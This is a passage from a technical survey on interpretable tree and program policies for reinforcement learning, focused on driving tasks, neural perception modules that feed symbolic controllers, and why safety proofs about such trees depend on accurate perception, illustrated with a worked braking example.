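In the remaining benchmark, a car has to leave a parking space between two others. The inputs are the distances to the cars in front and behind, the car's sideways position and its angle. The policies were trained on gaps of 12 to 13.5 units and tested on gaps of 11 to 12. Both kinds of policy did poorly on the narrower gaps. The success rate of the neural policies fell from 86% to 18%, and that of the programs, which were small state machines, fell from 26% to 16%. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did, so programs have a slight advantage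 if reliability matters most.

These experiments suggest that the program form contributes less to transfer than the 2018 paper claimed. A short program ignores most of its sensors, which can help on an unfamiliar track, but a network can get a similar benefit from fewer inputs or a different reward. In the Atari comparisons in Section 4, networks also did well when given short lists of object positions. A program with two inputs is still much easier to analyse than a network with three layers of 600 units.

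### A highway tree with a safety proof

Road driving adds other vehicles, and the simulator supplies their positions and speeds too. In the highway task of *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), the tree reads the position and velocity of the four cars closest to the agent as 16 numbers, four per car. On a real road, a perception module would have to detect every nearby car, estimate its speed and pick out the closest four before the tree could act.

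In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) report the strongest safety result for a driving tree. They trained a network to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, then distilled it into a tree with a modified procedure that favours safe decisions. The tree was safer than the network. They also proved that the learned policy avoids every catastrophic event if the vehicles follow a linearised model of the dynamics.

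*AI framework for autonomous systems*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, explains how this type of proof works for a method called SafeVIPER. The car has to overtake several vehicles on a highway and choose the right moment to change lanes, although the car in front may pull out to overtake as well. The researchers translate the tree into a logical formula and write two more, one for how the vehicles move and one for what counts as an accident. A solver then searches for a situation that satisfies all three. If there is none, the tree can't cause an accident in the model.

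The proof for toy Pong in Section 1 used the same method. A linearised model approximates the curved relationships in a vehicle's motion with straight lines, so a proof about the model applies to a real car only as far as the approximation is accurate.

The proof also applies only after perception. Fraunhofer IIS describes a processing chain that runs from perception through route and behaviour planning to the car's controls, in which the learned policy handles only behaviour planning. A separate institute, Fraunhofer IKS, developed a module that recognises objects in the camera image and attaches a safety assessment to each. The driving agent can use these assessments to judge when it is safe to drive and when to consult other sources. This is a sensible design, but the proof about the tree doesn't cover the module.

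### Training a driving tree directly

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained trees by reinforcement learning instead of distilling them from a network. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) are axis-aligned, meaning that each decision node tests a single feature. Each leaf contains a short linear formula, such as a multiple of the car's angle plus a constant, so the tree can steer smoothly instead of choosing from a few fixed angles.

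Gradient descent can also train soft trees, but hardening them afterwards can reduce performance (Section 3). In one driving task, keeping a car in a curving lane, a soft tree scored 465 and its hardened version scored −43,526. ICCTs avoid this problem by using hard tests throughout training and treating them as soft only when calculating the gradient.

In the lane-keeping task, the tree receives 12 numbers, including the car's sideways position, heading and turning rate. In the other three tasks, the car has to smooth the flow of traffic on a ring road or a figure-eight, and the tree receives the position and speed of every vehicle. On the single-lane ring this means 44 numbers for 22 vehicles. A camera on the car could not supply them all, since it can't see the far side of the ring. The average rewards were:

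| Policy | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure-eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 478 | 122 | 1,012 | 1,104 |
| Tree distilled by behaviour cloning | −359 | 123 | 503 | 831 |
| Tree distilled with DAgger | 395 | 122 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| ICCT with two features per leaf | 459 | 122 | 1,280 | 1,089 |

Paleja and colleagues emphasise that their trees beat neural networks by up to 33%. That figure is for the multi-lane ring and averages over three sizes of network, two of which had very uneven training runs. The best network scored 1,240, about 3% below the ICCT. The more dependable finding is that a tree with 16 leaves and 125 parameters nearly matched a network with 69,377 parameters at lane keeping.

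The table also shows how much the training data matters in driving. At lane keeping, a tree distilled by behaviour cloning failed badly even with 256 leaves, while a tree distilled with DAgger scored reasonably well with 16. The cloned tree probably failed because of the same drift as with the kart in Section 2.

In a physical demonstration, an ICCT controlled one of 14 small robot cars on a figure-eight course. Its inputs were again the speeds and positions of the vehicles. Paleja and colleagues evaluated the driving policies by reward. They argue that developers could verify such trees quickly, but they didn't prove that the cars wouldn't collide.

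### A tree over 64 laser beams

Some sensor readings fall between pixels and symbolic features. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) distilled a policy for a simulated car that must reach its destination among pedestrians who walk at random. The car's 64 laser beams cover the 180 degrees in front of it, and the full input contains about 200 numbers. The tree chooses one of 11 steering positions and one of 11 throttle settings.

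A laser reading is much easier to use than a pixel, because a test such as "is the reading of beam 32 below 5 metres?" checks whether something is close in a particular direction. But the reading doesn't identify the object, which could be a pedestrian or a kerb. The tree also has the same search problem as a tree on pixels, though on a far smaller scale. An axis-aligned tree may have to test all 64 beams to determine whether anything is within 5 metres. If the input included the distance to the nearest obstacle, one test would be enough.

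Li and colleagues also changed how the tree learns. VIPER's weights account only for the worst possible action, whereas Li and colleagues include the estimated loss from each action in the rule that chooses the tree's tests. The algorithm can then compare how much reward each action would lose on either side of a possible split. One version also penalizes disagreement with the oracle, which helps when the tree has to stay small.

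The best tree had an average return of 16.0, compared with 16.6 for the neural oracle, 15.6 for a version of VIPER that collects data only from the oracle, and 15.4 for behaviour cloning. A random policy averaged 8.5. The standard deviations were about 6 to 8, so the differences between the trees may not be meaningful. The results show more clearly that a tree can come close to a network on raw distance readings, at least in this simulator.

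Li and colleagues used the tree to explain the car's behaviour but did not prove anything about its safety. They marked the five most important beams in sample scenes and found that their tree gave more weight to obstacles ahead than the tree trained by behaviour cloning did. These pictures are suggestive, but they come from selected scenes and don't show how the car would act in others.

### Driving programs written by a language model

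More recent work uses CARLA, a detailed simulator of city driving with other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.2 writes driving policies as Python programs, so there is no neural policy to imitate. The programs take as input the lane offset (the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane) and the yaw error (the angle between the direction the car is facing and the direction it should be facing). The TORCS reward formula uses much the same quantities.

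COvolve's new idea is to make the task harder by having the language model write the environments as well as the policies, both as programs. In each round, the model proposes several changes to the current policy, and the system keeps the version that succeeds most often in the current environment. The model then proposes several new environments, and the system keeps the one in which the existing policies do worst.

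A policy that adapts to each new environment can lose its ability to handle the old ones. To prevent this, Sygkounas and colleagues keep all the earlier policies and test each one in every environment. From the results, they calculate the mixture of policies (a probability of choosing each one) that gives the highest average success in the least favourable environment. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from this mixture and follows it to the end.

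The mixture makes the agent harder to exploit but more work to verify. A proof that the agent never causes a collision would have to cover every program it might draw, because even a rarely chosen one could cause an accident.

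## How can a neural perception module feed a tree, and what does it cost?

The trees and programs in the last two sections mostly received their positions and speeds from a simulator or a console's memory. When the agent has only an image, a neural network can compute these quantities and pass them to the tree. The policy then has two parts:

z = g(o) and a = c(z).

The perception module g turns the image o into a short list of features z. The controller c, a tree or a short program, uses those features to choose the action a. A person can still read c and a solver can still check it, but g is as opaque as any other neural network. The encoders in Section 3 had the same structure, but their 16 features had no names, whereas each feature here is supposed to match a named quantity, such as the ball's height.

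How closely it matches depends on what g learns from. Researchers have trained perception modules on the game's reward, on unlabelled images, and on labels from a larger model.

### Learning the features from reward alone

An engineer often knows how to control a system once the right quantities are available. In *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients*, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019) therefore wrote the control program by hand and trained only the perception module, to output features that let the program earn a high reward.

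The obvious obstacle is that gradient descent can't pass through a program that jumps from one action to another. Their method avoids this by having the module output a probability distribution over features instead of a single value. At each step, the agent draws features z from that distribution and runs the program on them. Because the program has no adjustable parameters, the gradient for a whole episode is

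∇ log p(episode) = Σₜ ∇ log g(zₜ | oₜ),

which doesn't contain c at all. Training makes the features that came before above-average rewards more likely. Any program that finishes in finite time will work, so a decision tree would too.

In their cart-pole experiment, the module received four consecutive greyscale images of 32 by 128 pixels and output four features. The fixed controller pushed the cart right whenever

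(cart position) + 2.25·(cart velocity) + 30.74·(pole angle) + 7.07·(pole angular velocity) > 0,

and left otherwise. This is a three-node tree with one oblique test, much like the cart-pole program in Section 1. The agent came close to the maximum reward after about 3,000 training iterations, while a policy without the built-in program needed about 7,000.

The position and angle features matched the true values closely, but the two velocity features did not. Penkov and Ramamoorthy found that this controller could balance the pole without the velocities, so the module could earn a high reward without learning them. The program still contains a term called "pole angular velocity", and a reader would have no reason to doubt the name.

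Even the position and angle features matched the true quantities only after a correction for their arbitrary scale and rotation, which required one episode of labelled data. The scale and rotation are arbitrary because the reward depends on the actions, and each action here depends only on whether one weighted sum is positive. If a second module added 30.74 to the position and subtracted 1 from the angle, the sum wouldn't change. Both modules would produce the same actions and earn the same reward, but they would give different values for the pole's angle.

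A more structured program can constrain the learned features more tightly. In a Minecraft-like world of 5 by 5 squares, the controller was a route planner that needed the agent's position and orientation. The module learned the position well but made more mistakes about the orientation, which mattered less because the agent could move to any neighbouring square whichever way it faced. In a later task, the agent also had to find a block of wood. Reward alone could not have determined both positions, because shifting both by the same amount leaves the route unchanged. Penkov and Ramamoorthy therefore reused the module that had already learned the agent's position.

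Custode and Iacca, whose three-test Pong tree appeared in Section 3, also relied on the game score, but they evolved the image-processing part and the tree together instead of holding one fixed.

### Finding objects without labels

An alternative is to learn what the objects are before thinking about the task. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, did this for the SCoBots agents of Section 4, which had taken their objects from the console's memory. Their perception module is a chain of several parts:

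```
screen
  → detector: a box and an appearance code for each object
  → classifier: a name for each object, such as "ball"
  → tracker: which object in the last frame was the same one
  → fixed formulas: distances and speeds
```

The detector, an existing network called SPACE, divides the screen into a 16 by 16 grid. For each cell, it estimates whether an object is present, where the object's bounding box is and what the object looks like. It learns by redrawing the screen from these estimates and a separate description of the background, so nobody has to label the objects.

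Redrawing alone doesn't locate objects well enough, so Grandien and colleagues added two training signals based on motion. One guides the boxes towards areas that differ from the usual background. The other makes each object's appearance code similar from frame to frame and different from other objects' codes. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the codes into classes, which are named using a small set of labelled examples.

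They froze this module, trained a PPO network on its output, and then distilled the network into rules of the form "if these features lie in these ranges, take this action". Each rule describes a box, like a leaf of an axis-aligned tree. Unlike leaves, the boxes can overlap, and when overlapping rules give different actions, the policy uses the rule with the highest confidence. The rules were also numerous and had long conditions, which made them harder to read than a small tree.

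### What learned objects cost in Pong and Boxing

The experiment is valuable because it separates the performance lost to perception from the performance lost to distillation. Grandien and colleagues trained some networks on the true objects from the console's memory and others on the learned objects, then distilled both kinds of network into rules. They repeated this with one or two hidden layers, and with either all the relations between objects or a hand-picked selection. The highest possible score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

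| Game | Relations | Hidden layers | Network, true objects | Network, learned objects | Rules, true objects | Rules, learned objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | all | 2 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 4.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong | all | 1 | 17.0 | 5.4 | −15.8 | −3.2 |
| Pong | selected | 2 | 19.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Pong | selected | 1 | 14.6 | −1.0 | 10.6 | −3.8 |
| Boxing | all | 2 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 91.2 | 51.8 |
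| Boxing | all | 1 | 97.0 | 56.8 | 77.4 | 9.2 |
| Boxing | selected | 2 | 78.8 | 39.8 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Boxing | selected | 1 | 47.4 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 38.2 |

In Pong, the best rule set scored 15.0 with true objects and 14.4 with learned ones, so learned perception lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Distillation lowered it more, since the best network on true objects scored 19.0. In Boxing, perception lowered the score more than distillation did. The best rule set on true objects scored 91.2, within 2 points of the network it came from, while the best rule set on learned objects scored 51.8.

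The Pong result is fragile. In the other three set-ups, the rules on learned objects lost to the computer opponent, although two of the matching rule sets on true objects won. In one case, the learned objects gave a better score than the true ones. Each network was trained only once and each score is an average over five episodes, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop in Boxing is more convincing because it appears in all four set-ups, for both networks and rules.

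Detection scores would not have predicted this, because the detector and classifier did best on Boxing and slightly worse on Pong, where they often missed the ball. The score counts an object as found if the centre of its box is close enough to the true centre, so it ignores smaller errors in position. It also leaves out the tracker. Small position errors and tracking errors could both matter in Boxing, where the fighters stand close together and a few pixels can decide whether a punch lands. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the detector is too inaccurate for Boxing but don't establish which errors are responsible.

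Failing to detect an object can be worse than locating it imprecisely. When the detector misses the ball, the fixed formulas set every feature that depends on the ball to zero. The vertical distance is also zero when the paddle is exactly level with the ball, so a tree that tests this distance would treat a missed ball as a perfectly placed paddle. An extra feature for whether the ball is present would remove the ambiguity, but the tree would need another test.

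Misclassification can affect many features at once. In Skiing, the module found and named only about four out of five objects correctly, and it labelled many of the game's trees as the player. The formulas sort the objects of each type by distance from the player, so if the module puts the player in the wrong place, the distances to the gates and their order are wrong too. For Skiing, Grandien and colleagues tested only detection, because the delayed reward makes the game hard to learn even with good features.

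Tracking errors mostly affect speeds. The tracker assigns each new detection to the nearest object from the previous frame. When two objects cross, it can swap them, and the speeds calculated from their positions can be badly wrong for a frame even if the positions are correct. The errors last longer when the objects overlap for several frames.

The detector is also weak in rare situations because it learned from frames of random play, which may never include an object that appears only after a certain score.

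### Labels from a foundation model, with help from the reward

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, built INSIGHT, a system that uses the reward to improve its perception module after the module has learned about objects. SPACE was too slow for this, since an agent using it needed 50 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for INSIGHT.

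They took their labels from vision foundation models, large networks that can outline and follow objects in many kinds of image without training on the particular game. Trained agents first played about 10,000 frames of each game. One foundation model outlined the objects in every tenth frame, and another followed them through the frames in between. A small convolutional network then learned to predict from the screen which objects were present and their sizes and positions.

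During reinforcement learning, two controllers used this module at the same time. A neural controller played the game using the module's internal activations, which contain more information than the coordinates. A symbolic controller, a set of short equations over the coordinates, learned to imitate the neural controller. Training updated both the module and the neural controller to increase the reward, and continued to penalize the module for wrong coordinates. After training, the agent needs only the module and the equations.

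These equations contain squares, cubes and products of coordinates, so they aren't a tree. Their decision boundaries can curve, which makes them harder to verify than linear tests. The results are still informative about perception because the equations, like a tree, receive only named quantities. The table compares them with a network of the same design that had no object labels, and with a neural controller that received only the predicted coordinates:

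| Game | INSIGHT's equations | Network without labels | Network on predicted coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Beam Rider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 |

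The equations did better than the unlabelled network in seven of the nine games. But each game had only three runs, and in some games the results varied very widely, so the safer conclusion is that the equations roughly matched the network. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, INSIGHT had a success rate of 63% after five million steps, compared with 49% for the unlabelled network.

The last column is more surprising, because the neural controller on coordinates scored lower than the equations in every game except Enduro, even though it should be able to express more. Luo and colleagues conclude that coordinates are too limited for exploring a game from scratch. Imitating a good strategy with coordinates seems to be easier than discovering one, which is also an argument for distillation.

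They also had GPT-4 explain the Pong equations. According to its explanation of one decision, the action was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, which is the same shortcut the SCoBots tree took in Section 4. The explanation was also wrong about how the agent's own paddle moved, possibly because the predicted coordinates fluctuated from frame to frame.

### Labels from vision-language models

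After a foundation model outlines the objects in an image, we still need to choose which of their properties matter for the task. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can help with this choice. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a system that uses these models to select the features and write the code that extracts them.

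For Atari Skiing, ChatGPT-4o received example screens and basic facts about the game. The features it proposed were the positions of the skier, the nearest tree and the next gate's two poles, and the skier's horizontal speed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote code to calculate the positions from an outlined image. This code was far too slow for reinforcement learning, so a small network was trained on 7,000 images to copy its output, which it did about 20,000 times faster. With this network as the perception module, an axis-aligned tree adapted from the driving trees of Paleja and colleagues learned to play from reward. In Skiing, a simple grid world and a highway task, the tree's scores came close to those of a network trained on images.

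The accuracy figures compare the small network with the generated code, so they don't reveal mistakes in the code. To choose the code, the researchers generated 50 programs for each task, discarded those that crashed or always gave the same output, and kept the largest group that agreed. That group made up 72% of the programs in Skiing, but only 4%, or two of the 50, in each of the other two tasks. The paper attributes the low agreement mainly to programs using different scales for the same distance, but agreement between two programs is weak evidence that either is right.

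The largest copying error was in the highway task, for the position of the vehicle ahead in the same lane. The mean squared error there was apparently 1.153, compared with 0.027 and 0.021 for vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. A tree that has to avoid rear-end collisions depends on this position more than on almost any other feature.

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) applied a similar idea to a real robot arm. Its tree chooses the next skill, such as opening the microwave, and a separate controller carries it out. The features are answers to yes/no questions about the camera image, such as whether the bread is inside the microwave. A language model proposed the questions and the researchers edited the list. GPT-5.1 then answered them for recorded images, and a single linear layer on top of a frozen image network learned to predict the answers. The robot therefore doesn't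 need GPT-5.1 while it works.

The tree had at most seven levels and received the answers for the current and previous steps. Wen and colleagues scored it by how much of a task it completed before choosing a wrong skill. It averaged 95% at putting away fruit and snacks, 85% at heating bread, 95% at serving cola and 37% at making coffee. A vision-language model that chose the skills directly scored 43%, 68%, 20% and 5% on the same tasks. A linear classifier given the same answers as the tree scored 100% at putting away food but did worse than the tree on the other three tasks.

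Better labels also produced smaller trees. When Wen and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1's answers with similarity scores from CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, performance dropped substantially and the trees grew. A tree presumably needs extra tests to work around an unreliable feature, so poor perception can make the tree harder to read as well as lower its reward.

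A single bad feature can still change the action. In one bread-heating episode, the bread was already in the microwave, but the network gave that feature a value of 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave instead of closing it. Changing this one value to 1 corrected the decision. Named features help here, because someone could find the mistake by following the path through the tree. But the tree's test doesn't quite mean "the bread is inside the microwave", because the threshold is the value that best separated the training examples given this network's outputs. In another task, the threshold for whether a cabinet door was open was 0.29.

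### How much error can the controller tolerate?

Delfosse and colleagues (2024) trained SCoBots agents with artificial errors added to the objects from the console's memory. They made 5% of detections fail and added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. The agents did about as well as those trained without errors in eight of nine games, and noticeably worse in Kangaroo.

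This is encouraging, but the agents in the test were neural networks not yet distilled into trees. The errors were also random, and random errors tend to cancel out over several frames. A real detector may miss the same small object repeatedly, and those errors don't cancel out.

Small programs can be very sensitive even to random noise. The five-node Pong program in Section 4 compares the paddle's height with a prediction of the ball's height five steps ahead. Since the ball's speed is its change in height since the last frame, the program calculates

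gap = 6 × (ball height now) − 5 × (ball height one frame ago) − paddle height.

If each height has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of 3 × √(6² + 5² + 1²), or about 24 pixels. The program keeps the paddle still only when the gap is within 4 pixels of zero, so even with the paddle in exactly the right place, noise would make it move in about 87% of frames. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) suggest adding a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. This would reduce the problem but add another component between the image and the tree.

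The effect of a detection error also depends on which object it affects. Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, used a frozen SPACE detector and evolved short mathematical expressions to choose the actions. In a circus game, hiding an unimportant type of object didn't change the score, but hiding crucial objects, such as the rings of fire, 30% of the time cut the score from 7,690 to 4,200. When they refitted the expressions in another game to detectors from earlier in training, the score fell from 3,250 to 1,091 as the detectors' average precision fell from 85% to 42%.

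The detector sometimes split a ring of fire into four pieces. The expressions still worked because they consistently used one of the pieces. This is harmless while the agent is playing, but a variable that appears to give the ring's position actually gives the position of one piece.

### Training the parts separately or together

In several of these methods, the perception module learns to reduce a combined loss:

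(error against the labels) + λ × (loss on the task).

The two parts train separately when λ is zero. At the other extreme, Penkov and Ramamoorthy's perceptor gradients method uses no labels during training. INSIGHT and ConceptTree use both terms.

With separate training, the "ball height" feature is trained to match the ball's height, regardless of how the controller uses it. Each part is also easier to solve alone, as Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue, and an engineer can inspect or replace one part at a time. But errors accumulate. If the detector misses the ball for a frame, the tracker drops it and restarts without a previous position, so the speed is unavailable just after the ball returns. Separate training also doesn't prioritize detecting the ball accurately over detecting an object that never affects the action.

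Joint training can shift accuracy to where it matters. Luo and colleagues compared the coordinate errors of INSIGHT with those of a version whose perception module stayed frozen during reinforcement learning. The errors here are percentages of the screen's width or height:

| Game | Objects the policy uses, frozen | Objects the policy uses, joint | All objects, frozen | All objects, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
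| Pong | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Beam Rider | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Enduro | 12.2 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Space Invaders | 11.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Freeway | 18.7 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 16.3 |

In all five games, joint training reduced the error for the objects the policy uses, and the scores improved. The error over all objects rose slightly in three of the games, because the errors grew for objects that the policy ignores.

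Joint training can change features so that they no longer match their names. If a slightly wrong "ball height" leads to better actions, training on reward will favour the wrong value. Someone who reads the tree would then misunderstand it, and a proof about the tree would concern a different quantity from the one intended. The velocities in the cart-pole experiment never acquired their intended meaning, because no labels tied them to it. INSIGHT's features stayed closer to their names, probably because the penalty for wrong coordinates continued throughout training. But that penalty applies only to the labelled frames, which came from other agents' games, and a new policy may reach situations that those frames don't cover.

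A good score also doesn't prove that the features are accurate. INSIGHT scored 32.7 in Freeway, above the human score of 29.6, although its average error for the objects it used was almost 15% of the screen. An agent can play Freeway well despite such errors because the player mostly has to keep walking up the screen. The same error would make it impossible to play Pong well, because it is larger than the paddle.

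Wen and colleagues varied λ directly. Their task loss measures how well a linear classifier can predict the correct skill from the features. For each value, they report the percentage of the task completed with the best tree depth:

| λ | Fruit and snacks | Heating bread | Serving cola | Making coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 44.0 |
| 0.05 | 97.1 | 76.9 | 95.3 | 58.9 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 95.1 | 58.6 |
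| 0.2 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 |
| 0.5 | 96.8 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 66.6 |
| 1.0 | 92.4 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 80.4 |

A large λ greatly improved performance on making coffee, the task with the most ambiguous images, perhaps because the yes/no answers alone weren't enough to distinguish one stage from the next. Serving cola did best with a small λ and lost about 20 points when λ was large. Joint training doesn't always improve performance, and the best balance depends on the task. Wen and colleagues think that a large λ distorts the features, which is plausible, but they don't report how accurate the answers were at each setting. The coffee-making improvement could therefore come from better answers or from features that no longer match their names.

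A compromise is to train the perception module first, freeze it, and then fit the controller to the module's actual outputs instead of the true state. Grandien and colleagues did this, and iTRACE and ConceptTree fit their trees the same way. The controller can then compensate for consistent errors without changing what the module learned. For example, if a detector always places the ball two pixels too high, the fitted thresholds will be two pixels higher too. The features keep their names, but the thresholds are fitted to one detector, so replacing it means fitting the tree again.

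## What does a proof about the tree leave unguaranteed?

The safety proofs in the earlier sections describe a loop in which the tree receives the true state. If x is the state, x′ the state one step later, f the dynamics and c the tree, that loop is

x′ = f(x, c(x)).

An agent with a camera runs in a longer loop:

x′ = f(x, c(g(camera(x, e)))).

Here g is the perception module, and e stands for everything that affects the image besides the state, such as lighting, weather, dirt on the lens and other objects in view. If the tree uses speeds, g also needs the previous images, which the formula leaves out. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write the loop of a lane-keeping car in the same form. In their view, it makes no sense to prove anything mathematical about a real camera, because nobody knows all the conditions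 that affect the image or exactly how each one changes it.

A proof about the first loop carries over to the second if, at every step,

c(g(camera(x, e))) = c(x).

The two loops then take the same action in the same state and arrive at the same next state, so the deployed system never leaves the states that the proof covers. This condition is weaker than perfect perception, because only the actions have to agree. If a tree brakes at 30 metres and the obstacle is 80 metres away, an estimate of 60 metres does no harm. But nobody can check the condition for a real camera, since it contains the camera function itself. In practice, the guarantee is a conditional statement:

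The system stays safe from the starting states in the proof, for the number of steps the proof covers, if five conditions hold: the estimates are accurate, the module misses no objects and reports none that aren't there, every feature measures what its name indicates, the features include every relevant fact, and f describes the real system.

The verifier establishes that the conclusion follows from the conditions. It does not check the conditions.

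### How each condition can fail

A correct tree can still choose the wrong action if its input estimates are inaccurate. Suppose a lane-keeping tree receives the car's distance from the lane centre. At a roadworks site where the old lane markings are still visible, the perception module may use those markings and output a distance of zero for a car that is half a metre off centre. The tree then keeps the wheel straight, which is the right action for the distance it received.

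Missing an object is worse than misplacing it. In one foggy, rainy scene simulated in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), the detector missed the vehicle ahead, so the controller had no input that would make it slow down. The opposite error is detecting an object that isn't there. If the module mistakes steam from a manhole for a solid obstacle, the tree brakes on an open road and the vehicle behind may hit the car. Even then, a proof that the car never hits anything in front of it would still hold. Smoke and steam are a practical concern for driverless cars. In July, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reported a recall over this problem.

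A feature can also measure something other than its name suggests, as the cart-pole "velocities" did in Section 6. Suppose a module learns to estimate the distance to the car ahead from how high the car's wheels appear in the image. This works well on flat roads, where more distant cars appear higher up. But if the road ahead rises, a nearby car also appears higher up, and the module overestimates its distance. The feature called "distance" actually measures height in the image, which matched distance only on the roads in the training data.

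The fourth condition can fail even if every feature is exactly right. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, some Waymo robotaxis drove past signs closing a ramp. Whatever the cause was there, a tree that receives only the car's lane position and the distances to nearby vehicles would do the same even with flawless sensors, because none of its features indicates that the ramp is closed.

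The last condition is that the real dynamics match those the proof assumes. A proof that assumes dry asphalt doesn't cover a wet road, and a proof about a Pong tree that follows the opponent's paddle holds only for opponents that follow the ball. In a milder example, Bastani and colleagues proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node cart-pole tree keeps the pole from falling, but their model replaces the pole's curved motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

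The proof also covers only the first ten steps, which last a fifth of a second in the standard version of cart-pole. König and colleagues verified all six of their high-scoring cart-pole policies for ten steps, but for two of them they found starting states from which the policy fails before step 200.

A single cause can make several of these conditions fail. Rain blurs the image, hides lane markings and makes the road slippery, so it can break three of them at once.

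A feature that tells the tree to slow down or alert the driver when perception is unreliable can itself be wrong, because it also has to come from the perception module. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated this kind of failure in Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which may not detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and so may not warn the driver in time. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still asking Tesla for data in July 2026.

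### Controllers that are safe only with true values

Miao and colleagues measured how much perception can matter when the controller is sound. They simulated a car following another vehicle along a lane in CARLA, the driving simulator from Section 5, and combined three roads, six weather settings and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The controllers received the car's angle to the lane, its distance from the lane centre and its distance from the vehicle ahead. A tree would also receive a few named quantities like these, though the controllers weren't trees.

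With the true values from the simulator, the car drove safely in all 54 scenarios. Miao and colleagues then had two neural networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, supply these values instead. They had fine-tuned both networks on images from the simulator and added a depth camera. The car now left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 scenarios, all except the nine with clear skies.

The runs with true values took place in the same fog and rain, so the weather caused the failures only by affecting perception. The failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary driving, because Miao and colleagues chose five extreme weather settings. The 54 safe runs were also tests, not proofs. Still, the comparison shows directly that c(x) can be safe while c(g(camera(x, e))) is not.

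### A braking tree with a correct proof

A small invented example shows how much error a proof can tolerate. A car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle more than 30 metres away. It can brake at 8 m/s², so its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The tree decides every 0.1 seconds:

```
Is the car already braking?
    yes → keep braking
    no  → Is the estimated distance at most 30 m?
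              yes → brake
              no  → keep driving
```

With exact sensing, the proof starts from the last decision before braking, when the distance was more than 30 metres. The car covers 2 metres between decisions, so it is still more than 28 metres away when it starts to brake. It needs 25 metres to stop, so at least 3 metres remain.

If the module overestimates the distance by up to δ metres, the tree may not brake until the true distance is just over 28 − δ metres, which leaves a margin of only 3 − δ metres. The car can crash if δ is more than 3.

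Missed detections use up the same margin. When the module finds no obstacle, assume it reports a very large distance and the tree keeps driving. Each missed frame at the moment when braking should begin costs another 2 metres. With k such frames in a row, the distance left at the end is at least

3 − δ − 2k metres.

One missed frame leaves at least 1 metre. With two, the result can be −1, which means that a crash is possible.

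The table follows a car that happens to be 30.5, 28.5, 26.5 and 24.5 metres from the obstacle at four successive decisions:

| Error | Distance when braking begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.5 m | stops with 3.5 m left |
| distance overestimated by 2 m | 26.5 m | stops with 1.5 m left |
| one missed frame, at 28.5 m | 26.5 m | stops with 1.5 m left |
| both of the above, with the missed frame at 26.5 m | 24.5 m | hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s |
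| distance overestimated by 4 m | 24.5 m | hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s |
| two missed frames, at 28.5 and 26.5 m | 24.5 m | hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s |
| exact sensing, but a wet road allows only 6 m/s² | 28.5 m | hits the obstacle at 7.6 m/s |

The proof about the tree is correct in every row. In the rows that end in a crash, one of its conditions is false.

The timing of missed frames matters as much as their number. Missing the obstacle at 60 metres has no effect, and once the car is braking, the tree no longer uses the distance. Two missed frames cause a crash only if they are the first two within 30 metres and the first falls between 28 and 29 metres. Physical systems often tolerate brief errors in this way. Hsieh and colleagues give this as a reason to analyse the whole loop, since an occasional wrong classification can be harmless to the car even when it violates a requirement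 placed on the network alone.

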